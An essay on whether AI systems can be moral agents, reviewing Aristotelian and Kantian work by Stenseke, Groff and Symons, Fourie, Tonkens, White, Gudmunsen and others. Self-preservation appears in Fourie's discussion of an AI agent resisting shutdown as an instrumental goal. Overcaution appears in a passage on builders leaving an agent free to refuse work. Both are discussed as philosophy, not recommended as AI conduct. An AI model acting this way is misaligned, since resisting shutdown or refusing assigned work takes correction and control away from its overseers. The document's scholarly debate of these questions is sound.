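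Some kinds of training resemble habituation more closely than others. A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote, which is more like attending lectures than like practice. Aristotle criticized people who expect to become good through theory, comparing them to patients who listen carefully to the doctor but do nothing he tells them. Reinforcement learning is closer to practice, because the system acts, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. But a child who learns to share comes to take pleasure in sharing, and Aristotle treats that pleasure as the sign that she has acquired the virtue. A score that alters a model's weights is not obviously a pleasure. Adults also continue to form their characters through their actions, whereas developers usually fix a language model's weights before releasing it.

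*Virtue and artificial moral intelligence* proposes using the stages of moral development as a scale for AI systems. At each stage, a learner becomes more sensitive to what virtuous action involves and gains more control over it. The scale measures how suitable a system is for judging instances of virtue and vice. This requires less than being virtuous, just as a music critic doesn't need to play the lyre.

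### Stenseke's virtuous agents

In *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, Stenseke (2022) built agents that learn virtues by acting. Most earlier projects had only developed concepts or handled simple tasks. Marcello Guarini, for example, had trained networks to classify cases as permissible or impermissible without giving them explicit principles, but the classifications had no consequences for the networks.

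The design, from an earlier paper by Stenseke, defines a virtue by what it does, not what it is made of. One part of the system recognises what kind of situation the agent is in and passes it to the relevant virtue, which selects an act. Another part classifies the outcome, and a reward system strengthens or weakens the virtue according to whether the outcome served the agent's goal. Stenseke calls this reward eudaimonic, after *eudaimonia*, Aristotle's word for flourishing. He uses "practical wisdom" broadly, for the agent's learning from experience.

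The agents live in BridgeWorld, a simulation with a central island and four outer islands. Food grows on one outer island at a time and moves every four days. Each day every agent crosses a bridge to look for food, comes home and eats. On one outward crossing in ten, the agent falls into the water and drowns unless another agent that crossed the same bridge pulls it out, at the risk of drowning too. Agents can also ask each other where the food is, and beg. So each agent sometimes has to tell the truth or lie, attempt a rescue or ignore a call for help, and share food or refuse.

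Every agent has three virtues: honesty, courage and generosity. Each is a number between −1 (deficiency) and +1 (excess), following Aristotle's idea that a virtue lies between two vices. An agent gives food to a beggar if its generosity is above zero. It attempts a rescue if its courage exceeds the strength of the current, which varies at random over the same range. A rescue always succeeds when the current is −1 and always fails when it is +1. At 0 the chance of success is one half, if the random numbers are evenly spread.

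Two people die when a rescue fails, and one dies when nobody attempts it. Rescues therefore save lives on balance only when they are more likely to succeed than fail, and the level of courage that keeps drownings lowest is 0, halfway between cowardice and recklessness. Aristotle warned that the right mean for a person need not be the arithmetical midpoint, and here it is the midpoint because of the numbers Stenseke chose.

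Stenseke gave different populations different goals. Selfish agents learned from whatever served their own survival, and others learned from praise and blame. Another group combined selfish and selfless goals. A comparison group did not learn and changed only through deaths and births. Stenseke ran each population of 100 agents for 1,000 days and repeated every condition ten times. In some conditions, an agent could also copy the virtues of a moral exemplar, a more successful agent with the same goal.

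| What the agents learned from | Mean death rate | Mean death rate with exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (comparison group) | 2.452 | – |
| Selfish goal | 3.037 | 4.076 |
| Praise and blame | 2.218 | 2.286 |
| Selfish-selfless hybrid | 1.843 | 1.803 |

The hybrid agents' death rate was about a quarter lower than the comparison group's, and the selfish agents' was about a quarter higher. Exemplars made the selfish agents much worse, because agents that copy a successful egoist tend to become egoists themselves. The agents that learned from praise did only slightly better than the comparison group, whose death rate varied a good deal from run to run. Stenseke attributes their small advantage partly to the fact that praise encouraged reckless rescues and giving away too much food. Aristotle similarly doubted that honour was the goal of life, because it depends on the people who bestow it.

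Stenseke expects the objection that his approach is really consequentialist, because the agents learn from outcomes. He replies that outcomes guide the learning but the agent's character produces the act. He also admits that he judged the agents by a death rate that none of them could observe. Finally, he admits that he matched each kind of situation to a single virtue, so honesty never conflicts with generosity. Aristotle's agents most need practical wisdom when virtues conflict in this way.

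The agents also did not choose what counted as flourishing. An agent given the selfish goal becomes very good at ignoring those who are drowning. Stenseke calls that conception of eudaimonia inappropriate, but the agent could not reach that judgment from its own experience. In his doctoral thesis, *How to build nice robots*, Stenseke (2025) argues that developers should build moral machines from the bottom up, with close attention to the human practices in which the machines will operate. That would give designers better goals to put in, but the goals would still come from the designers.

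### Making, acting and being alive

Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, think that machines don't reach even the lowest of Aristotle's grades, voluntary action. A voluntary act needs a desire inside the agent and knowledge of what the act is for. A machine's power comes from outside it, and so does its goal, which people define in its algorithm. The machine can only look for efficient means to that goal, so its operations are closer to what Aristotle calls forced, like the movement of a sailor carried by the wind.

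Sison and Redín tie voluntary action to life through Aristotle's idea of the soul, the inner principle by which a living thing moves itself. A single-celled animal, for example, looks for food, breaks it down and turns it into its own substance without anyone prompting it. In human beings the same principle includes reason. They conclude that consciousness, intention and free will come together as parts of a human life, and that engineers cannot add them to a device one at a time.

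On this view, machines make things rather than act. Making (*poiesis*) has an end outside itself, such as a chair, and it matters little to the quality of the chair whether a person or a machine produced it. Acting (*praxis*) has its end in itself, so how and why someone acts is part of what makes the action good. Someone who gives to the poor as a publicity stunt has not acted generously, though the poor get the same money. Sison and Redín class computers as instruments of production, which people should judge by their usefulness, and assign praise and blame to the people behind them.

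The objection that machines choose only means needs care, because Aristotle thinks that a doctor doesn't choose whether to heal either, and that nobody deliberates about whether to live well. But the Greek phrase translated as "means" is broader than the English word. It can include working out what an end amounts to, such as what living well requires of someone with a sick parent and a new job. A machine with a fixed numerical target has nothing like this to work out, but a language-model agent told to "help this customer" has to work out what counts as help, at least if the customer wants something that would ruin him.

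The comparison with force is less convincing. The wind moves the sailor regardless of what he knows, whereas a language-model agent will often do something different if given different information. Its designers shaped it, as parents shape children, and Aristotle says that early habits make all the difference. If having a character shaped by others made a person's acts forced, nobody would act voluntarily. Sison and Redín must also claim that a child has desires of her own for her upbringing to work on, and that a machine has none.

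The distinction between making and acting also depends on that claim. Because the distinction sorts activities by their ends, it cannot show by itself that a machine never acts. Describing an agent's refusal to lie as merely producing a sentence assumes that the agent did not refuse for the sake of honesty.

Sison and Redín add that being good at chess is different from being good, since moral agency extends to every part of life, while machines work in single domains. That was true of most machines in 2021, but it isn't true of a language-model agent that can write code, book a journey and give advice about a quarrel. They concede that nobody can verify the soul empirically, but think that without it we would struggle to tell the living from the nonliving. Biologists make that distinction fairly well using metabolism and reproduction, but it takes more argument to get from those criteria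 to a conclusion about who can be a moral agent.

### Whether a machine could be practically wise

In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Groff and Symons concede much more, allowing for the sake of argument that a machine could learn to respond as a person of good character would in ordinary circumstances, though without the feelings. They call this nice-teenager morality, after the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse's remark that nice adolescents lack something that morally mature adults have. These adolescents lack practical wisdom, which Groff and Symons argue a machine could not acquire by learning.

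Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. No rule can tell an agent what is wise in every situation. The trouble is not that such a rule would be too long. "Do what the wise person would do" is short, but it helps only those who can already tell what that is.
2. A machine-learning system acts on patterns in its training examples, or on rules that its makers supply.
3. When two of the principles behind its training conflict, it needs a way to rank them. More training might supply a ranking, but that ranking could have exceptions too, and would then need ranking in its turn.
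4. So the system cannot rank competing values except arbitrarily, which is what practical wisdom is for.

Step 4 makes two claims, that such a system ranks arbitrarily or not at all and that a wise person does neither. Groff and Symons illustrate the first with Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind trained to follow 19 rules. According to its developers, it followed the rules fairly reliably, but it could not decide between them when they conflicted. Doctors who allocate scarce treatment face such conflicts all the time, because respect for each patient may conflict with fairness to everyone else. Morality can also conflict with something else, such as art. Gauguin left his wife and children to paint in Tahiti, and some people who forgive him would not forgive a bad painter who did the same.

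In a more everyday case, a man has promised to water his colleague's geraniums every day, then gets the chance to see Primus, a band he has wanted to see all his life. Groff and Symons think many of us would forgive him for going and breaking his promise. They expect the machine to be like a teenager who insists that a promise is a promise.

That expectation is out of date. A current language model is more likely to suggest that he ask a neighbour to water the geraniums, as a wise friend would. Groff and Symons could answer that the model is repeating what sensible people tend to write. They say that machine-learning systems aim at what is normal or probable in their training data, which makes them conformists. Testing this would require cases where the usual answer is wrong, and judges wise enough to recognise a better one.

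The regress in step 3 is a problem for humans too. If a wise person needed a principle to rank honesty against kindness, she would need another to rank that principle against its rivals. Groff and Symons avoid this by saying that she exercises a power of judgement instead of applying a principle. But a neural network also settles conflicts between its learned tendencies without looking up a ranking. It may settle them badly, but that does not follow from the regress.

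In *Artificial Phronēsis as a Regulative Ideal in Robot Ethics*, Vallor argues that practical wisdom unites several faculties, including perception of what matters in a situation, emotional attunement, imagination and deliberation, and that artificial agents have none of them. Language models now perform some tasks that call for these faculties well enough that we can no longer tell from their output alone whether they have them. Emotional attunement is probably the easiest to doubt, since a model may find the right words for someone's grief without feeling anything.

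Groff and Symons also think that their question depends on what causes are. Many philosophers understand causation through regular sequences, in which events of one kind follow events of another, always or with some probability. Groff and Symons call this picture nomological. Aristotelians start from powers, or capacities to do something, and regard laws as descriptions of how things behave given their powers. A habit looks enough like a regular sequence to fit the nomological picture, but they argue that practical wisdom does not fit, because its only regularity is that the wise person reliably finds the right thing to do. Anyone who believes in practical wisdom must therefore give up the nomological picture for human beings as well.

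An Aristotelian may be happy to do that, but a neuroscientist who thinks that brains run on regular sequences will not. She can say either that no human is practically wise or that regular parts can add up to a wise whole, but if she says the second, she has no reason to exclude machines. Stenseke similarly argues that single neurons, biological or artificial, may strictly follow rules although the behaviour of the whole network does not. Believing in powers does not rule out machines either, because Groff and Symons say that artefacts have powers, and they would still have to show that an artefact could not have this power.

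Groff and Symons's concession may matter more for moral agency than their denial. Parents and courts hold sixteen-year-olds responsible for a great deal, so a machine that really had the morality of a nice teenager would be a moral agent or close to one. But Groff and Symons grant only that a machine's behaviour might match such a teenager's. They add that anyone who fears a superintelligence should not be reassured by the idea that it would have a teenager's moral judgement.

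### Ends of one's own

A machine that behaved just like a nice teenager might still have no ends of its own. Fourie (2025) gives a reason to think so in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, though the paper's subject is instrumental goals rather than virtue or moral agency. Instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources or staying switched on, help with almost any other aim.

In the *Physics*, Aristotle says that natural things, unlike artefacts, have within them the source of their own characteristic changes. He remarks that if someone planted a wooden bed and the rotting wood put out a shoot, what grew would be wood, not a bed. The bed is for sleeping on only because people make and use it for that. Fourie treats AI systems as artefacts in this sense. Silicon conducts electricity by nature, but a system's aims come from the people who design, train and deploy it. They may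 impose several aims at once, and these may conflict. An artefact also has a looser unity than an animal does. Its owners can put it to a new use, whereas a horse cannot turn into a cow.

Fourie explains instrumental goals by what Aristotle calls hypothetical necessity. If there is to be a house, there must be bricks or something like them. Likewise, if a system is to complete long tasks where resources are scarce, it will have to get resources, even if no designer gave it that goal. An agent that resists being switched off may therefore be doing only what its task requires. A plant benefits itself by turning towards the light, but on Fourie's account the agent's resistance serves an end that people imposed, so it is poor evidence that the agent has a good of its own. He concludes that developers should expect to manage such goals rather than eliminate them.

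But something shaped for another's purposes can still have a good of its own. Shepherds bred and trained the sheepdog for their purposes, yet she can be well or ill, content or miserable, whatever happens to the sheep. Unlike the bed, she can fare well or badly. Whether a machine could is a separate question from who gave it its goals, and Fourie allows that AI systems can have rich internal dynamics and even modify themselves. It is at least unclear what faring well would be for a current language model, since finishing a task is good for the user but it is hard to say what it does for the model.

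### The premise in dispute

Sison and Redín's argument requires the premise that virtue is the excellence of a living kind with its own good. Aristotle reaches this premise by asking what human beings characteristically do. Just as a good eye sees well, a good human being lives well through the activity peculiar to humans, which involves reason. The virtues are the traits that such a life needs. If virtue is this kind of excellence, a machine cannot have it, however well the machine behaves.

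The premise applies to every candidate in the same sense, so it is not an arbitrary rule against machines. But it explains responsibility less well than virtue, since an oak is alive and has its own good, yet we don't hold it responsible for anything. If life matters to agency, it is because a living creature has something at stake in what happens. A being that had something at stake without being alive would then be a problem for the theory, and Aristotle had no such being to consider.

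Some engineers base a machine's virtues on its role rather than on a living kind. Plato and Aristotle both connect virtue with performing a function well, so a self-driving truck and a robot that looks after children would need different virtues. But an instrument of torture, such as a thumbscrew, also has a function and can perform it excellently. To call excellence in a role a moral virtue, the engineers must know that the role is worth filling, and for that they need some account of the human good.

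They could use the human good itself as the standard. On this version, honesty is a virtue because people live badly among liars, so an honest machine could have the virtue without having a good of its own. But the machine would lack the reason Aristotle can give a human being to care about honesty, which is that living honestly is part of living well for her. The only reason left for the machine would be that honesty is good for us. Aristotle also calls human beings political animals, so the good in question might be shared from the start. Tonkens objects on different grounds, arguing that a virtuous person would not create such a machine.

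Some human virtues would not apply to machines. Aristotle thought it absurd to praise the gods for courage or for returning deposits because, although they are alive and intelligent, they have nothing to fear and owe nobody money. Temperance concerns the pleasures of food, drink and sex, for which a language-model agent has no appetite. Honesty and discretion carry over better, since an agent that handles someone's e-mail could deceive people or reveal secrets.

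If we set the premise aside, a company meets many of Aristotle's conditions. It deliberates in meetings and acts on what it decides. Its habits can outlast its staff, and it may deal fairly for decades. The premise is harder for a company to satisfy, because its founders gave it its purpose and its owners can change that purpose. If a company prospered while its workers, customers and owners were all miserable, it would be hard to say for whom things had gone well.

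### Whether a language model has a character

A theory without the premise would still require a firm character. Fraser Watts writes in *The Role of Cognitive Architectures in the Modelling of Human Virtue* that virtue ethics rests on the assumption that virtuous people are consistently virtuous. He cites N. T. Wright, who compares this consistency to Brighton rock, a seaside sweet with the town's name running all the way through the stick.

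Asking a language model about its character is of little use, for the same reason as asking it to justify its acts, and its conduct is better evidence. Suppose an agent makes mistakes that users would learn of only if it told them, such as deleting a file while repairing a program, entering a wrong figure in a tax return, or forgetting a booking. Researchers could test whether it reports its mistakes in all these tasks, including when the user is rude or when reporting a mistake means that the task counts as a failure. Ordinary adults are not perfectly consistent either, so it would be unfair to hold the agent to a higher standard.

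Like Kant, Aristotle would require more than consistency. The agent must also choose the honest act for its own sake, and researchers could get some evidence of whether it does by removing the rewards for honesty one at a time.

It is also hard to say which character would be the model's own, because a developer can instruct the same model to be a scrupulous bookkeeper in one conversation and a swindler in another. A human actor can play both parts too, but he has a character outside them, which his neighbours can judge by whether he pays his debts. If a model kept some commitments in every role, such as never taking a real user's money even when playing the swindler, those commitments would be the best candidates for a character of its own. If it kept none, the only characters would be those of the roles, and there would be no one to blame after the conversation ended.

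## Whether a made agent can be free, and whether it may be made

Kant and Aristotle described what a moral agent is like, but they had little reason to ask whether people may make one, since the only known way was to have and raise a child. Engineers who built an artificial moral agent would choose its purpose and try to choose its values, so they would face two objections that ordinary parents don't. First, a moral theory might forbid creating the kind of agent it describes. Second, an agent that got its values from a designer might never hold them as its own, in which case nobody could fairly praise or blame it for acting on them.

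### Tonkens's challenge

In 2009 Ryan Tonkens argued that people who try to build a Kantian moral agent will fail even if the engineering succeeds. If the engineering fails, the machine will still need human direction, and people can go on treating it as a tool. If it succeeds, the builders will have broken the moral law that they gave the machine. The argument, which White quotes at length, has roughly these premises:

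1. A moral theory that engineers build into a machine must permit them to build it. Otherwise they are hypocrites to ask the machine to follow the theory.
2. A Kantian agent must be free to do wrong.
3. Machine ethics wants machines that never do wrong.
4. People would build moral machines to serve human purposes. They would therefore treat the machines merely as means, which Kant's formula of humanity forbids.
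5. A machine that followed the moral law would have to recognise that its own creation broke that law, and so would find its own existence abhorrent.

Tonkens's argument about freedom implies that the machine engineers want is not a Kantian agent, and his argument about means implies that they are not permitted to build one that is. He adds that a machine that was an end in itself would deserve respect as an equal and have rights like ours. He thinks people should refuse machines that status until someone gives a good reason to grant it.

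The first premise's demand for consistency concerns the builders more than the theory. A father who smokes may be a hypocrite when he tells his son not to, but his advice is still good. Tonkens also makes the stronger claim that the moral standing of the builders' act carries over, in some sense, to the machine's existence. The premise about self-condemnation depends on this claim, which is much harder to defend than a rule against hypocrisy.

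### Freedom to do wrong

Machine ethics often aims higher than human conduct. Anderson, Anderson and colleagues say that one of the field's founding aims is to create autonomous agents that do not copy the "imperfect" patterns of human behaviour. Tonkens takes the goal to be a robot whose rules fix everything it does, so that it has no free will. His example is a military robot that could not hold its fire after a sound order to shoot. White replies that a truly moral machine would disobey such an order rather than commit an injustice.

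But an agent that never does wrong may still be able to. A choir treasurer may have had the chance to empty the choir's account every week for thirty years and never taken a penny. Tonkens accepts this distinction in a note to *Out of Character* (2012), which says that virtuous people certainly have the ability to act viciously but simply do not do so. A free machine could therefore have a perfect record, but its makers could not guarantee that in advance.

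The philosopher Laszlo Versenyi had already conceded this in 1974. White reports that Versenyi thought a free and rational robot could be perfectly safe only if its makers also gave it almost infinite knowledge of what helps or harms people in any conceivable situation. Versenyi did not think this possible even in theory. He argued that the only way to make moral robots safe for people was to make them "morally isomorphic" with people, identical in structure and programming. Such robots would still be about as dangerous as people are.

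Engineers may well prefer guaranteed behaviour to moral agency in a machine, and for a lift or a pacemaker they would be right. But hospitals employ surgeons who could choose to kill their patients, because they want a surgeon's judgement and cannot get it from someone who has no choice in how to act. People might want both freedom and reliability from a machine, and the conflict between the two does not show that a machine could not be free.

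### Using a machine merely as a means

Kant's formula forbids treating a person merely as a means. When you hire a plumber to mend a pipe, you use him as a means, but Kant has no objection so long as you also treat him as a person with ends of his own. So building a moral machine for a purpose does not show that people would treat it merely as a means.

People have children for all sorts of purposes, such as help on the farm, company in old age or a playmate for the first child. Some parents conceive a child partly because blood from her umbilical cord could treat her older brother's illness. If they then love her as they love him, and refuse later treatments for him that would harm her, it is hard to say that they have used her merely as a means. But if they give her away as soon as the hospital has the blood, they have used her merely as a means. They may have conceived her for the same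 purpose in both cases, but in the second they gave her up because they had no further use for her.

Tonkens could reply that most parents want a child at least partly for her own sake, whereas the reasons people give for building moral machines all concern human ends. But nobody can conceive a child for her sake in the way they can feed her for her sake, because before conception there is no child to benefit. Parents can want there to be someone whose good they will then care about. An engineer could want the same, though perhaps few do. Tonkens observes in 2012 that the problem of disrespecting a machine's autonomy arises only once the machine has some.

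The premise is therefore false as a claim about every possible moral machine, but it may still be true of many projects. Suppose a company plans to build a moral agent, hire it out day and night, ignore what it wants, and delete it when a cheaper one comes along. The company already does wrong when it builds the agent, just as a couple would do wrong if they conceived a child in order to sell her.

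Giving an agent a job need not be like that. White points out that autonomous people often do as they are told in a team or a family, and that this is compatible with autonomy as long as they can also say no. To escape the charge, a builder would have to leave the agent able to refuse work and respect its refusals. White complains that military commanders regard that ability as a malfunction.

### Virtuous machines

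Wallach and Colin Allen recommended virtue ethics as a promising framework for moral machines. In *Out of Character* Tonkens replies that virtue ethics, too, forbids the creation and use of virtuous autonomous machines. Some of his reasons concern the machine itself. In Rosalind Hursthouse's version of virtue ethics, whether a thing flourishes depends on its purpose, and Tonkens assumes that this includes a purpose given to it by its makers. Once a machine is a moral agent, its makers have to consider how it fares and whether it would have consented to its role. For example, he suggests that selling a later model of sex robot might amount to forced concubinage if it lacked the ability to refuse sex only because its makers had left that ability out.

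He also asks what kind of person would make such a thing. Hursthouse argued that a woman may have a right to an abortion and still act callously in exercising that right. Similarly, an engineer could have a right to build a machine and still show a vice in building it.

This is a good way to criticise particular engineers, but it is hard to get a general prohibition from it. Virtue ethics judges an act partly by how and why someone does it, so someone could probably create a moral agent from good motives and with proper care, as good people do when they raise children and teach them trades. Tonkens suggests that giving a robot a say in deciding its purpose would respect its autonomy, though he leaves open whether this would be enough and presumes that developers do not intend to do it. He also grants that there may be a way to build moral machines that is consistent with the ethics those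 machines follow. His worries do not necessarily apply to machines that only give moral advice. That exception might cover a language model that answers questions, but not the same model once it can send e-mails and spend money.

### A duty to build, and a clear conscience

Versenyi argued from the same two formulas as Tonkens and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In White's summary, Versenyi argues that a moral agent is an end in itself whether its body is human or mechanical, and that the moral law directs us towards moral ends, which need not be human ends. If we can make robots that would pursue those ends, we neglect one of our natural gifts by not making them. Kant held that no one can will such neglect as a universal law, so Versenyi concludes that we ought to make the robots.

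The first part is a good reading of Kant, who tied dignity to rational nature and not to the species. The last part overstates the duty to develop our gifts. Kant allows latitude in this duty, so everyone must cultivate some talents, but nobody has to cultivate all of them. A gifted violinist may become a doctor, and a couple who would make excellent parents may decide to have no children. This duty also cannot justify using someone merely as a means, which Kant forbids without latitude. Versenyi's argument therefore gives a Kantian a reason to build moral robots if building them is otherwise permissible, which Tonkens denied.

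White answers that complaint by appealing to conscience, which he thinks Tonkens neglects. Kant writes that a person who knows he has followed his conscience has done all that anyone can demand of him. White infers that people who create a Kantian agent in good conscience, and then let it exist as an end in itself and pursue its own duty, have not necessarily broken the moral law.

White's appeal to good conscience does little to answer Tonkens. In the passage White relies on, Kant is discussing guilt, and he allows that a conscientious person can be mistaken about her duty. A sincere engineer might therefore be blameless and still have done something the moral law forbids. White's other condition, that the makers let the agent live as an end in itself, does answer Tonkens. Makers who meet this condition are not treating the agent merely as a means, whatever they felt when they made it.

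White describes an agent that condemns its own existence, waking every morning logically committed to self-disgust that only its own destruction could cure. He thinks it would be spared this if its makers had a clear conscience. But even if the makers did wrong, the agent would have no reason for self-disgust. A woman who learns that her conception resulted from a crime can condemn what her father did without finding anything abhorrent in herself. In Kant's theory, her dignity comes from her capacity for morality, which the crime did not reduce. An artificial agent could likewise conclude that its makers should never have built it and still keep its promises. It would also have grounds to refuse if they asked it to help build another.

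White also notes that Kant approved of a certain kind of self-contempt, or at least of the fear of it. Kant thought that someone who dreads nothing more than examining himself and finding himself worthless has the best protection against corrupt motives. White concludes that an artificial agent would also need the capacity for this dread. That seems right, but Kant's person dreads finding that he has acted badly, and an artificial agent did not build itself.

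### Values that someone else designed

A further question is whether a manufactured agent could be responsible for what it does. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, defines a moral agent much as Semler does and holds that responsibility requires autonomy. Autonomy here means self-rule, which takes more than running without supervision but less than Kant demanded. Gudmunsen examines what he calls the Design Hypothesis, the claim that designing an agent always deprives it of the autonomy that responsibility requires. He finds the idea in work by Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, who compare programming a robot's character to manipulating a person.

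The comparison draws on well-known thought experiments, including one by Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works hard and enjoys it. Her colleague Beth has a full life and works less. After failing to persuade Beth to change, their dean hires rogue scientists to rewrite her values to match Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, is surprised at herself, and fully endorses her new life. Many people judge that Ann's way of life is her own but Beth's is not, even though their minds now work alike.

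In another of Mele's cases, the interference comes before the agent exists. Diana, who can calculate the whole future of a deterministic world, assembles a human zygote atom by atom so that the resulting man, Ernie, will perform exactly the actions she has planned for him. Ernie grows up, deliberates well, and performs them all. Derk Pereboom adds a case in which neuroscientists program a man at the start of his life to reason selfishly, so that decades later he decides to commit a murder. Pereboom thinks that if the man would not be responsible had the scientists acted a few seconds before the murder, he is not responsible when they acted at the start of his life either.

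Philosophers who think that freedom is compatible with determinism disagree about whether Beth and Ernie are responsible. Harry Frankfurt and Gary Watson hold that responsibility depends on what an agent is like now, not on how it came to be that way, so both can be responsible. John Martin Fischer excuses Beth but not Ernie, because the scientists overrode values that Beth already had, whereas Ernie had no earlier values for Diana to override. Gudmunsen excuses both.

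His reason is a condition he calls Agentless Sources, under which you are not autonomous in doing something if another agent's action is the *causal source* of your doing it. The causal source, an idea he takes from Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias, is the cause with the strongest and most dependable connection to the action. When you travel home, the source is normally your own decision, because you would have stayed if you had decided to stay. If a kidnapper was going to take you home whatever you decided, the source is the kidnapper. Gudmunsen does not require the other agent to intend the result, so Diana would still undermine someone's autonomy if she fixed that person's conduct as a foreseen side effect of another plan.

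On this condition the Design Hypothesis is false, because design does not have to make the designer the causal source, although it usually does. Someone designing a golf ball for the moon, for example, will use a heavier material to get the same result in weaker gravity. Because designers adjust for circumstances, their purposes are a more dependable cause of what happens than the circumstances are. Gudmunsen concludes that no present artificial system is autonomous, including those that engineers produce by machine learning. Intending the agent to be free would not help, because the engineers would still choose the parts that limit what it can do. He thinks that values produced at random would avoid the problem but would probably not produce a coherent agent. He proposes letting artificial agents evolve, since evolution is not an agent.

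A variation of Mele's shows the difficulty with Agentless Sources. Beth passes through an electrical field that happens to give her Ann's values. No one did it to her, so Gudmunsen accepts that she is autonomous. Yet she lost as much as the Beth whom the scientists changed, since both went to bed with one set of values and woke up with another that they had never considered. If the Beth changed by the scientists does not own her new values, it is hard to see why the Beth changed by the field does.

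Perhaps an agent's involvement seems to matter because it gives us someone else to blame. When Ernie does what Diana planned, his victims can be angry with her, as they could not be with a storm. But two people can be to blame at once. White remarks that parents may be liable for what their children do, as well as for mistreating them, and that engineers should be answerable for their machines in both ways. The parents' liability does not imply that the child, once grown, is liable for nothing.

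### Training and upbringing

If another agent's influence can take away autonomy, parents might seem to take away their children's. Gudmunsen replies that chance and evolution, not the parents, determine a child's genes. Her upbringing may determine some habits and tastes, for which she is perhaps not autonomous, but it leaves enough of her conduct up to her that she is responsible in general. He contrasts this with a cult that indoctrinates a child from birth. As an adult, she may lack autonomy in so much of what she does that she is not responsible in general.

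Upbringing plausibly differs from indoctrination, but the causal source of a person's values does not explain the difference well. Suppose a mother teaches her daughter honesty, adapting her methods whenever they fail, so that the girl would have turned out honest under almost any other circumstances. The mother then looks like the causal source of the honesty, which would mean that the daughter is not autonomous when she tells the truth. That can't be right, because moral education would then destroy the autonomy it aims at whenever it worked. A better explanation is that the daughter could have rejected the lesson if she had found it wanting, because her mother gave reasons, answered objections and let her meet people who disagreed. A cult prevents its members from rejecting its teaching in this way.

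The first round of training a language model does not resemble what happened to Beth. The network's weights start as random numbers, so there are no values to override, and Fischer's reason for excusing Beth does not apply. In later rounds, however, developers often take a model that already behaves in settled ways and train it to behave differently. If the model were already an agent with values of its own, doing this without its agreement would be much closer to what the dean's scientists did.

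Developers also have more control than parents have. They choose the text, decide which responses to reward, and, unlike parents, can start again if they dislike the result. They still have far less control than Diana. Millions of people wrote the text, and none of them alone is the source of what the model does. Developers also cannot foresee how an agent will act in most of the situations it meets. Suppose it is settling a dead man's accounts and has to decide whether to tell his daughter about a debt he had hidden. The developers gave it some general dispositions, but its decision may depend more on what it finds in his letters. Gudmunsen's test applies to actions one at a time, so his verdict that every present system fails seems premature for an agent like this.

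The more important difference seems to come after training. A child who begins to doubt what her parents taught her can change her mind, and the change lasts. A language model can criticize its own values thoroughly in one conversation and still begin the next with the same values, because conversations usually don't change its weights. People can own values they didn't invent, but a value is more clearly someone's own if criticizing it could lead her to give it up. In this respect a current model is more like the child raised in a cult than an ordinary child, although the cult suppresses criticism, while the model's criticism just has no lasting effect.

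This is a fact about how developers now build models, and they could change it, for example by letting an agent's considered objections influence its later training. They might have good reasons not to, since an agent that can revise its values can make them worse, and Tonkens was right that builders tend not to want that kind of freedom. A trained model therefore differs from an educated child in how closely someone else controlled the result and how far the agent can still alter it, not simply in having been manufactured or trained.

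Both are matters of degree, which fits the other test agents. A three-year-old's parents control most of what she is exposed to, and she cannot yet evaluate it, so her values become her own as she grows up. The dog is an awkward case for Gudmunsen, who thinks that breeders more or less designed dogs, but also that animals are normally autonomous because most of what they do comes from evolved drives. Even if the dog is autonomous, it would not be a moral agent unless it also responded adequately to moral reasons. A new firm might do only what its owner decides, while an old one may have procedures that no single person could overturn, and ways of revising them when they turn out badly. The old firm's policies are then its own in a sense that the new firm's are not.

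### Objections to building and objections to the account

Many countries forbid cloning a human being. If someone did it anyway, the clone would be a person with the same duties and rights as anyone else, and the ban would not be evidence against that. The same holds for Tonkens's claims about means and self-condemnation. If true, they would be reasons not to build a Kantian machine, but they would not show that Kant's account fails to cover such a machine once it was built. In fact, they depend on the account covering it, because only something the account covers can be wronged by being used merely as a means.

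The premise about freedom could threaten a comprehensive account only if no manufactured thing could have the freedom that moral agency requires. Tonkens shows only that machine ethicists do not want machines to have that freedom.

The question of who owns designed values matters to an account of moral agency because owning one's values may be a condition of being a moral agent. Someone who agrees with Frankfurt that history is irrelevant must accept that a manufactured agent with the right capacities is responsible. Someone who thinks history matters can exclude some machines, but must also exclude people whose histories are similar in the relevant ways. Either view could be part of a single account for humans and machines. Such an account could not hold that design cancels responsibility in machines while equally thorough indoctrination leaves it intact in people.

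Gudmunsen wants artificial moral agents because he thinks human beings share biases that they cannot correct by consulting one another, and that agents with values of their own could help expose those biases. People could achieve this only with agents that were able to disagree with them, and they would have to take the disagreement seriously. Tonkens's charge about means may therefore not apply, even though the purpose is a human one.

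## White's single account built from Aristotle and Kant

White has made the most explicit attempt to give one account of moral agency for humans and machines. He takes his idea of a person from Aristotle and his idea of a lawgiver from Kant, then uses the biology of self-maintaining systems to describe both in terms that could fit a machine. White begins with the relation between an agent and the community it lives in, whereas Powers and Olson began with a procedure and Stenseke with a set of traits.

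White explains why he wants a single account in an earlier chapter, *A General Theory of Moral Agency Grounding Computational Implementations*. He thinks nobody can judge a robot by its justifications, as Moor proposed, until someone describes human moral agency in terms that could also fit a computer. Until then, Moor's explicit agents, or even his implicit ones, might already have some of what makes humans moral, and we couldn't tell. White raises a similar problem for the philosopher Erich Dietrich, who proposed that people build a morally better race of machines and leave the Earth to it. The builders would first have to say what makes one agent morally better than another.

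### From self-governing cities to persons

"Autonomous" combines the Greek words for "self" and "law". The Greeks called a city autonomous if its people lived under laws they made themselves rather than those of another power. White infers that autonomy first belonged to groups, and that individuals shared in it by taking part. "Person" has a similar history. It comes from *persona*, a character in a play, who has a role only in relation to the other characters.

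He finds the same idea in the *Politics*, where Aristotle calls human beings political animals and compares a man without a city to an isolated piece in a board game. Humans can speak, so they can share a sense of what is just and unjust, and cities depend on that sense. White concludes that a person is a member of a community who helps to administer justice in it. A farmer who takes only her share of the water during a drought helps to administer justice, even though no court is involved.

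White then says that a bad man, who uses the community for his own ends, is neither autonomous nor a person. This is a problem because it seems to excuse the people we most want to blame. Aristotle doesn't need this claim. He calls man without justice the worst of animals because man is born with weapons, such as intelligence, that he can turn to bad ends. A landlord who cheats his tenants with a clever contract still has those abilities, and on Aristotle's account he is a responsible agent with a bad character. White could say the same if he separated the capacity for justice from its exercise, as Semler does for moral agency in general.

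### The kingdom of ends

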